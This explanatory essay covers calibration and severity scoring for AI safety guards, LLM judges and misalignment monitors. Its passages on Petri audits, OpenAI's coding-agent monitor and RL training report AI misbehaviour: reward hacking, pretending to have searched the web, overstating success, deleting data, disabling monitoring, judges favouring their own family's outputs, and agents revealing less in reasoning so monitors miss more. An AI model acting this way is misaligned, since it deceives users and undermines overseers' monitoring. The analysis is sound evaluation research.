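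FlexGuard may also have had an advantage on FlexBench. An LLM proposed the benchmark's labels before people corrected them. Its reported agreement with people, 69.9% and 63.2%, matches that of the judge that supplied FlexGuard's training scores. This suggests that they are the same model, so FlexGuard and the benchmark may share some of its biases. On other public test sets, which have ordinary safe/unsafe labels, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard in loose mode both averaged 84.0 on prompts, and FlexGuard was slightly ahead on responses (88.3 against 87.6).

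### What an unsafe rate hides

Severity grades also help measure what a model does after safety training. OpenAI's older method taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a replacement that rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a borderline violation reduces the reward only partly, while a severe one reduces it to zero however helpful the answer is.

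The researchers measured the share of unsafe answers and then had a reasoning model grade how harmful those answers were. The four grades, from negligible to high, combine how bad the worst outcome would be with how likely it is. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, were moderately or highly harmful. The figure was 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the new method.

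These are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they can fall without any real improvement. If 43 of a model's 100 unsafe answers are seriously harmful and a new version adds 50 trivial violations, the seriously harmful share drops from 43% to 29%, even though the number of seriously harmful answers hasn't changed. Added trivial violations can't explain the result here, since GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

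A controlled experiment with two otherwise matched models came closer to doing so. On openly malicious requests, the model trained with the new method gave slightly more unsafe answers than the one trained to refuse, so it was worse by unsafe rate alone. But its unsafe answers to these requests were less harmful on average, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the additional failures were probably minor. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many minor failures a developer would accept to avoid one serious failure.

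Human ratings also showed a change in severity. Reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), without seeing OpenAI's policy. When the ratings were collapsed to two labels, 85% of o3's answers and 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's were safe, so GPT-5 Thinking gave a third fewer unsafe answers. It gave half as many answers rated 0. In the controlled experiment, the safe share rose from 87% to 90%, so unsafe answers fell by about a quarter, while answers rated 0 fell by a third.

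A yes/no measure can miss failures by AI agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested whether attackers could make an agent misuse its tools. A filter on the tools reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 on the paper's severity scale because the agent caused the harm through a different channel. This shows that the definition of a successful attack was too narrow, though one episode is too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

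### The case for a flag

Two labels have practical advantages when a policy is fixed and clear. A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" can finish after one word, while FlexGuard writes a justification before its score. On a service that checks every message, the extra text costs money and delays each reply.

Binary labels for training are also easier to collect. Most public safety datasets already have them, whereas severity tiers need detailed rules for each topic and annotators who have learned those rules. Ding and colleagues report that their professional annotators could label about 25 items an hour from scratch. The rate rose to 90 when an LLM proposed labels, but this makes it easier for the LLM's mistakes to enter the data.

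Flags are also easier to audit than risk scores. If a written rule bans dosage advice above the medical limit, a reviewer can compare the answer with the rule and say whether the flag was right. A reviewer would find it much harder to say whether a risk score should have been 58 or 61, yet that difference decides whether the user sees the answer if the threshold is 60. The SafeAtlas-VL annotators agreed only weakly with small score gaps, which suggests that people often couldn't settle such a dispute. A justification for the score gives the reviewer something to check, but the exact number still needs defending.

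Some rules apply regardless of severity. A company that bans all sexual content involving children doesn't want a classifier to allow an example because it seems mild. The decision to block needs only a yes or no, though a severity score could still help an investigator decide which report to open first.

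## Calibration and the choice of a threshold

Turning a score into a decision is much easier if the score is calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 break the rules.

### Ten scored answers

Suppose a guard model gives ten answers a probability of being unsafe, and an expert then checks each one.

| Guard's score | Answers | Real violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
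| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

A reliability curve plots the share of real violations against the guard's score. For a perfectly calibrated guard, the curve is the diagonal, where the two are equal. All three of this guard's points lie below the diagonal, so its scores overstate the risk.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal. It groups the cases into bins by score and weights each bin by its size:

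$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{share}_b - \text{score}_b\right|.$$

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses this measure for LLMs that mark students' answers. For the ten answers, the measure is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.17.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a violation counts as 1 and a harmless answer as 0. Each of the three violations scored 0.9 adds 0.01, while the harmless answer scored 0.9 adds 0.81. The ten squared differences sum to 1.75, so the Brier score is 0.175.

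A guard that gave all ten answers a score of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero, because four of the ten are violations, but it would be useless because it would not separate violations from harmless answers. The Brier score also penalizes this failure, so this guard's score would be 0.24, which is worse than the first guard's 0.175. AUROC measures only the separation. It is the chance that a random violation has a higher score than a random harmless answer, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.85 for the first guard and 0.5 for the constant one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That is true when a fixed threshold triggers an action, but not for a review queue.

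Ten cases are far too few to test calibration. Even if 90% of all answers given a score of 0.9 were violations, a sample of four would include at least one harmless answer 34% of the time.

### Checking a severity grade

An expert can check a probability by counting violations, but a severity of 7 out of 10 has no similar event to count. Developers can still test whether severity grades put outputs in the right order, whether raters use them the same way, and whether they match a separate assessment of the harm.

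The order of a scale's levels is its easiest property to test. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs rate household hazards for robots, such as wiping a hot stove burner, from 1 to 10. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. The researchers averaged the ratings, divided them into four levels, and asked three colleagues to order 30 pairs of hazards from different levels. The majority's order matched the levels in 28 pairs. This is good evidence for the order, although half the pairs came from levels at least two steps apart. The comparison doesn't test the distances between levels or the positions of the cut-points, which the researchers chose to suit the spread of the ratings.

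Raters can rank behaviors in the same order and still differ in strictness, so the same threshold can trigger a review with one rater's scores but not with another's. Estimating each rater's strictness, as Kennedy and colleagues did, corrects for this.

Comparing grades with assessed harm takes more work. A toxicologist could estimate the likely injury from each painkiller answer, and the developer could check that the grades rise with the estimates. Developers can also define a level in terms of an event. If "serious" means that a doctor would send the reader to an emergency room, the developer can ask doctors whether they would, and compare the predicted probability of "serious" with how often they say yes.

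Some judges also give a confidence score with each grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a calibration error for yes/no rubric items but not for graded ones. On one set of graded essays, confidence had no relation to how far off the grade was (a correlation of −0.03 over 1,548 judgments). On a set of chatbot replies, the quarter of one judge's grades with the highest confidence were exactly right 86% of the time, compared with 67% overall. A developer therefore can't assume that confidence will predict accuracy on a new task.

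### Why yes/no labels can teach a probability

A single yes/no label contains no probability, but a guard can learn one from thousands of labels. As with the tablet advice that one labeler in five objected to, the guard's average loss is lowest when its score equals the share of similar answers labeled as violations, so training pushes the score toward that share.

Calibration can fail in two ways. A model that fits its training labels too closely becomes overconfident on new cases. The training data may also contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic does. If half the training examples are violations, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one output in 1,000 is a violation in real use, and violations otherwise look the same, the odds shrink by a factor of 999 and become 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%.

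An LLM judge prompted for a score from 0 to 100 has usually had no such training on the task, so nothing ties a score of 85 to a frequency. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalyzed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored from 0 to 1 and GPT-5 had scored as a more trusted reference. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers. It gave 0.85 or higher to 86% of them, while GPT-5 did so for 48%. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.39. Using GPT-4.1-nano's scores directly as predictions of GPT-5's was slightly less accurate than predicting GPT-5's average score for every answer.

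### How well calibrated LLM judges are

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of getting a judge's probability that answer A is better than answer B. One was to ask the judge for the probability, and the other was to calculate it from the judge's token probabilities. For 490 pairs, the table shows the average probability in each range and how often A actually won.

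| Range | Stated probability | A won | Token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probabilities implied near certainty that A was better, A won only 61% of the time. The averages weight every probability range equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains, so they aren't standard expected calibration errors (ECEs). Some ranges may contain few pairs, which could explain why A won less often when the stated probability was 0.69 than when it was 0.43.

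Token probabilities can still improve a judge's scores. Wang and colleagues compared a judge's most probable grade with the probability-weighted average of its grades, and also measured the squared error of the resulting predictions. On RewardBench, where every pair has a single correct winner, this error is the Brier score.

| Scale and method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9, most probable grade | 0.118 | 0.192 |
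| 1–9, weighted average | 0.102 | 0.155 |
| 1–99, most probable grade | 0.134 | 0.221 |
| 1–99, weighted average | 0.108 | 0.156 |

Calling every pair a tie would score 0.25. The weighted average does better partly because it can represent a slight preference. The 99-level scale had a higher error than the 9-level scale in every row, so more levels didn't produce better predictions.

LLMs tend to answer with a few round numbers, which also makes their calibration harder to measure. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out that most bins are then nearly or completely empty, which makes ECE unreliable.

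### Recalibrating on a trusted sample

Developers can fix poorly calibrated scores without retraining the judge. They collect reliable labels for a small sample, learn how the judge's scores relate to those labels, and convert all other scores accordingly.

Logistic fitting assumes an S-shaped relationship,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a + b s)}},$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the labels. With only two numbers to estimate, it can work with few labels, but it can't represent a relationship of a different shape. Isotonic fitting assumes only that higher scores never mean lower risk. Suppose a sample has 100 answers at each of the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90, with violation rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The rates for 70 and 80 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both 25%.

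For the ten answers above, isotonic fitting replaces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.75, 0.33 and 0. The Brier score falls from 0.175 to 0.142 and AUROC stays the same. Fitting and testing on the same answers overstates the improvement, so developers need separate samples for the two steps. Neither method can separate answers that have the same score. If 61% of answers score 0.85, recalibration gives all of them the same new number.

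Rare violations also make the sample harder to collect. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including none. Developers can instead label more of the high-scoring transcripts and then weight the sample to match real traffic.

Sood proposes calibrating judge scores into pairwise win rates instead of absolute quality. The judge scores two models' answers to each prompt, and the difference $z$ between the scores becomes the probability that the first answer is better:

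$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}.$$

Swapping the answers turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, as it should. In the reanalysis, the fitted $\beta$ was 4.26, so scores of 0.86 and 0.81 imply a 55% chance that the first answer is better, and a difference of 0.3 implies 78%. Averaging these probabilities over many prompts estimates how often one model beats the other. This estimate depends on the conversion staying valid for new prompts, and it may not if the judge behaves differently on another topic.

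Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality, because it picked the better answer in 73.6% of pairs where its scores differed. But this figure leaves out ties, and falls to 64% if each tie counts as half. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.39 implies that about 63% of pairs are in the right order. The comparisons come from the same scores, so they can't contain more information than the scores do.

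A cleaner check used 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts. The judge chose one answer over the other in 26 pairs and was right in 22. However, 18 of those 22 involved a model set up to be unhelpful. Across the 29 pairs without that model, the judge made a choice in eight and was right in four.

A calibrated win rate is easier to interpret than a raw score of 0.84, although Sood acknowledges that it isn't enough for a safety filter.

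### One bad transcript in 1,000

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, of which 100 are bad. It catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

A monitor that sounds 95% accurate is wrong in ten of every eleven alerts. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half its alerts to be right.

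If the monitor also stores a score, reviewers can start with the most suspicious transcripts. The table assumes that scores for good and bad transcripts are both normally distributed with the same spread. The monitor's error rates then imply that the two average scores are about four standard deviations apart, which determines the error rates at other thresholds.

| Good transcripts wrongly flagged | Alerts | Bad transcripts caught | Alerts that are right |
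|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2,370 | 98 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.13% | 218 | 83 | 38% |
| 0.02% | 91 | 68 | 75% |

A team with time to read 218 transcripts would find 83 of the bad ones by reading those with the highest scores first. With only the 1,094 unranked flags, it would have to pick 218 at random and would find about 19. Ranking helps less if the monitor gives hundreds of transcripts the same top score, as LLM judges tend to do.

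Storing only flags also fixes the threshold. If the policy changes or the team later doubles in size, the team can immediately apply a new threshold to stored scores, but it would have to rerun the monitor to replace stored flags. It also can't recalibrate a record that contains only flags.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose wrongly blocking a harmless answer costs $C_F$ and letting a violation through costs $C_M$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being a violation, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$ and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Blocking is cheaper when

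$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If blocking a harmless answer has a loss of 1 unit and letting an insult through also has a loss of 1, the threshold for insults is 0.5. If letting a lethal dose through has a loss of 999, the threshold for dosage advice is 0.001. The developer therefore needs an estimate of severity as well as a probability. FlexGuard's default thresholds come from its scoring rules, not from a calculation of losses.

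The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block an answer scored 0.9 even if, after correcting for how rare violations are, the probability of a violation were only 0.9%.

Someone has to read every alert in a review queue, including the false alarms. A transcript is therefore worth reading if its probability of being bad, multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent, outweighs the effort of reading it. The choice of threshold should depend on how many bad transcripts the additional alerts contain. Lowering the monitor's threshold to go from 218 alerts to 1,094 adds 876 transcripts to read and finds 12 more bad ones, or one for every 73 read. The average across all 1,094 alerts, which include 95 bad transcripts, is much higher, at about one for every 12. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if catching one more bad transcript justifies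 reading 73.

### Petri's scores from 1 to 10

Developers now use graded scores to audit their own models. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions. *Scorer*, part of the tool's documentation, describes the default dimensions, which include "concerning", for concretely dangerous behavior, and "needs_attention", for anything that warrants a closer look. Anthropic uses the scores to select the most concerning transcripts for human review, which requires only that the scores rank transcripts reliably.

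Judges' scores are less reliable as absolute measurements than for comparing runs. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a guide for Petri users, recommends such comparisons because judges "are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions" but are reasonably consistent within one rubric.

Comparing two models cancels out a judge's strictness only if the judge is equally strict with both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. If such a judge were told or could infer which model wrote a transcript, its bias would favor Claude over a competitor's model. Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias but leaves any error they all share. According to *Petri*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, the company's comparison of Claude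 Mythos Preview with other models used scorers from three providers.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a 2026 collaboration that included Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, compared the scores of Petri's judge with human annotations of whether a model had said it was being tested. The researchers then changed the judge to score one dimension at a time and averaged the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which agreed best with people. Their post doesn't state how close the agreement was. For "concerning" behavior, they kept the original prompt, which covers all the dimensions at once, and they don't describe a similar comparison with people.

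Anthropic summarizes its automated audit mostly by comparing models. For example, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5. The wider assessment generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. The company acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, caught several recent incidents. Reviewers can read high-scoring transcripts to find out how many alerts are correct, but they also have to read low-scoring ones to estimate how much the judge misses.

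### OpenAI's categories and severity levels

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer the last turn of real past conversations. The researchers used a separate LLM grader for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and counted the flagged answers. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

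These results test the accuracy of the forecasts but not of the graders. If a grader missed half of all deceptive answers both before and after release, the forecast would still look perfect. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they note that these graders may be imperfect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that assigns a category of misalignment and a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI could check this definition against people's judgments by showing users a sample of level-3 cases and counting how many object. Level 4 is for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on the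 agent's apparent purpose as well as the damage.

OpenAI had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks.

| Monitor's grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks | 34 tasks |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

A yes/no flag for any misalignment would have marked about 7,400 of Astra's tasks, mostly for lesser faults such as overstating success, and the 34 serious cases would have been hard to find among them. Flagged cases would also have dropped by about 30% from Sol to Astra, while level-3 cases fell by 53%.

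With cases this rare, even a small false-alarm rate matters. A monitor that wrongly assigned level 3 to one task in 2,000 would produce 27 false alarms, most of Astra's 34. If both models had 27 false alarms, the real numbers would be 46 for Sol and 7 for Astra, so the improvement would be proportionally larger than reported. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests, so every level-4 alert on real work so far has been false.

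Missed cases could distort the comparison in the other direction. The monitor bases its judgment on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior, some of the 53% drop reflects weaker detection. To check this, people would need to review a sample of unflagged tasks from both models, including each agent's recorded actions as well as its reasoning.

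## What happens when a model is trained against the signal

A biased judge does limited harm while developers use its scores only to measure a model. Once they train the model on those scores, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent, including those the judge overrates. The judge's accuracy on the model's earlier answers then poorly predicts its accuracy on new ones.

Even a judge with an answer key can fail this way. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school math problems and gave the judge, a larger model, the correct answer to every problem. The small model still learned to earn high rewards with wrong answers, and its true performance collapsed partway through training.

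### How much style sways a judge

In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, restyling the losing answer flipped about 35% of LLM judges' comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. The assertive, wordy and flattering versions had nearly the same effect. Larger judges were no more resistant. Llama-3.3-70B changed 38% of its comparisons, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B changed 33%.

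In the pairs the researchers had matched for quality, both answers followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, the only thing the judges had to consider. When the judges scored each answer separately, the two scores usually tied, as they should have. In direct comparisons, the judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although they had that option.

Ties probably explain part of the gap in flipped verdicts. Suppose a judge thinks two answers are worth 5.4 and 5.6 on the 7-point scale, and rewriting the lower-rated one in an assertive tone adds half a point. In a direct comparison, the rewritten answer now wins, 5.9 to 5.6. If the judge gives whole-number scores, they change from 5 and 6 to a tie at 6, which doesn't count as a flip even though the judge is equally biased. Tripathi and colleagues calculated scores as averages weighted by token probabilities, which would almost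 never match exactly, so the high rate of ties suggests that they rounded the scores.

Ties can't explain another of their results. Two of the judges had to rank an answer that followed all three formatting instructions above one that broke some of them, so a tie counted as a failure. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scores stayed about as accurate.

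This is good evidence that comparing made these judges more sensitive to style. But the study covered four open-weight models and one numerical scale, and it left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) also found that comparisons strengthen LLM judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers. It proposes PRePair, in which the judge reasons about each answer separately before comparing the two. PRePair reduced the bias on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and did better than separate scoring on an ordinary benchmark. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from how the judge reads the answers, which a developer can change while still having the judge record comparisons.

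A model in training could exploit the same weakness. When Tripathi and colleagues restyled the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six chatbots, those three climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. But separate scores aren't necessarily safe to train on, even if restyling rarely changes which answer wins. Training responds to differences in reward, so a style that shifts an answer's score can affect what the model learns without changing the winner.

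### How training amplifies small differences

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training pushes the probability up or down.

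| Rewards for four answers | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.21, 0.91 | 0.35 | −1.01, +0.99, −0.99, +1.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. If a judge gives two confident answers 0.71 and two equally good cautious ones 0.70, it pushes the model toward confidence as strongly as a program that marks two answers right and two wrong would push it toward correctness. The division also amplifies random noise, but noise averages out over many prompts, while a bias pushes the same way each time.

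A small bias matters much less when the answers differ in quality. In the third row of the table, a difference of 0.01 changes the advantage by only 0.03. The bias matters most when all the answers are about equally good, which happens more often as the model improves.

Coarse grades protect against some of this. A judge that rounds to the nearest tenth gives 0.7 to all four answers in the second row, so training doesn't favor any of them. The ties that made it hard to pick the best answer for a training set are useful here. But a pass mark of 0.705 would turn the same scores into 0, 1, 0 and 1. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two scores 0.01 apart fall on opposite sides of a single pass mark about 1% of the time. Under pass/fail grading, a small bias therefore has no effect on training in most groups of answers, but has its full effect in a few.

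Developers can also drop the division by the standard deviation, as Ackermann and colleagues did. The second row's advantages then shrink to ±0.005, a hundredth of the first row's. This requires the size of the difference between rewards to be meaningful, because it now determines how much the model learns. Dropping the division doesn't stop a model from exploiting larger errors, since the collapse in the math experiment happened without it.

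Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing steep gradients during training. They argue that a judge's mistakes often look like narrow peaks, where a slight change in the answer earns a much higher reward. The penalty steers training toward flatter regions, and it prevented the collapse in the math run. They don't show that it helps where the judge is wrong over a broad region, for example by scoring confident prose slightly higher on every topic.

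Pass/fail rewards have their own drawback, shown in the last row. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all pass or all fail. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, this happens with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For 16 attempts, that is 3% when the model succeeds a fifth of the time and 85% when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Most of the computation used on hard problems is then wasted. A graded reward or a checklist of yes/no items can still separate a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one.

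When only one of 16 attempts passes, its advantage is +3.87 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.26. The large advantage is useful if the passing attempt solved the problem, but if it passed only because of a flaw in the test, the algorithm reinforces the exploit just as strongly.

### A pass/fail reward for factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested whether a coarser reward could produce a more truthful model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on questions that people had asked chatbots. For each answer, their system retrieved passages from web pages, and a larger model checked the answer against them for contradictions. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the larger model found none and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

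They compared it with two graded rewards. One, VeriScore, splits an answer into factual claims and rewards the share that the retrieved passages support. The other is an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | Average of ten ability tests |
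|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors most and did little harm elsewhere. VeriScore reduced false claims in long answers nearly as much, but the model trained with it became much worse at open-ended chat. On the smaller model, VeriScore lowered the chat score less (from 41.7 to 38.4), but the binary reward did better in long answers by a wider margin (37.7% false claims, against 46.9% with VeriScore).

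The comparison may not be entirely fair. The researchers planned to stop a run if any ability test fell by more than 10%, yet the VeriScore model's chat score fell by 23%. An earlier version of that model might have been a better compromise.

The binary reward and VeriScore create different incentives. Suppose each claim in a biography is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others. A biography with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims 49% of the time, so a model can raise its binary reward by leaving out claims it is unsure of. The expected VeriScore is 95% at both lengths, so leaving out claims raises it only if the remaining ones are more likely to be true. A model can also raise its VeriScore by adding safe but vague or irrelevant statements, which Chen and colleagues observed.

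Training with the binary reward mostly removed false claims from the biographies the model wrote. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

Further experiments help separate the effect of a binary reward from the effect of what the reward measures. When the same verifier rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This is the most direct evidence for the binary format, because the verifier was the same. But converting VeriScore to pass/fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, still made the model worse at chat. An answer could pass that test with half its claims unsupported, whereas one contradiction was enough to fail the retrieval-based test. The binary format helped only when combined with a strict judgment of the whole answer.

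### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

A different pass/fail rule can make models less truthful. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's guess at someone's birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading.

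"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Adding levels to a scale doesn't remove the incentive to guess if admitting uncertainty still gets a low grade.

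The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If answering should be worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. "I don't know" scores 0.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
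|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, guessing pays at every level of confidence. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure does better by abstaining. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models from late 2025, all since superseded, using 4,326 factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. This reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and scored the models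 by it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At zero penalty, where abstaining earns nothing, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead.

Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by never answering, even though each question included the penalty for a mistake. Stating the rule was therefore not enough to stop overconfident guessing. The researchers used the rule to score the models, not to train them, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from it.

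### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

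$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore does best by stating $p$, the true probability, as its confidence. A model that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average if it states 0.7, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. When the model states $p$, its average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a perfect score. Some other scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable rule must limit the penalty.

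Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The table also shows results on six unrelated sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
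| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right/wrong reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary right/wrong training, the model was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect if it gave every answer 100% confidence. Its stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). Adding the Brier term nearly removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point.

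Part of that improvement is easier to achieve than it looks. A model that stated 62% for every question would also have a calibration error near zero, with a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.69, so it had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones moderately well. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 0.21, less than half the ordinary model's but still large.

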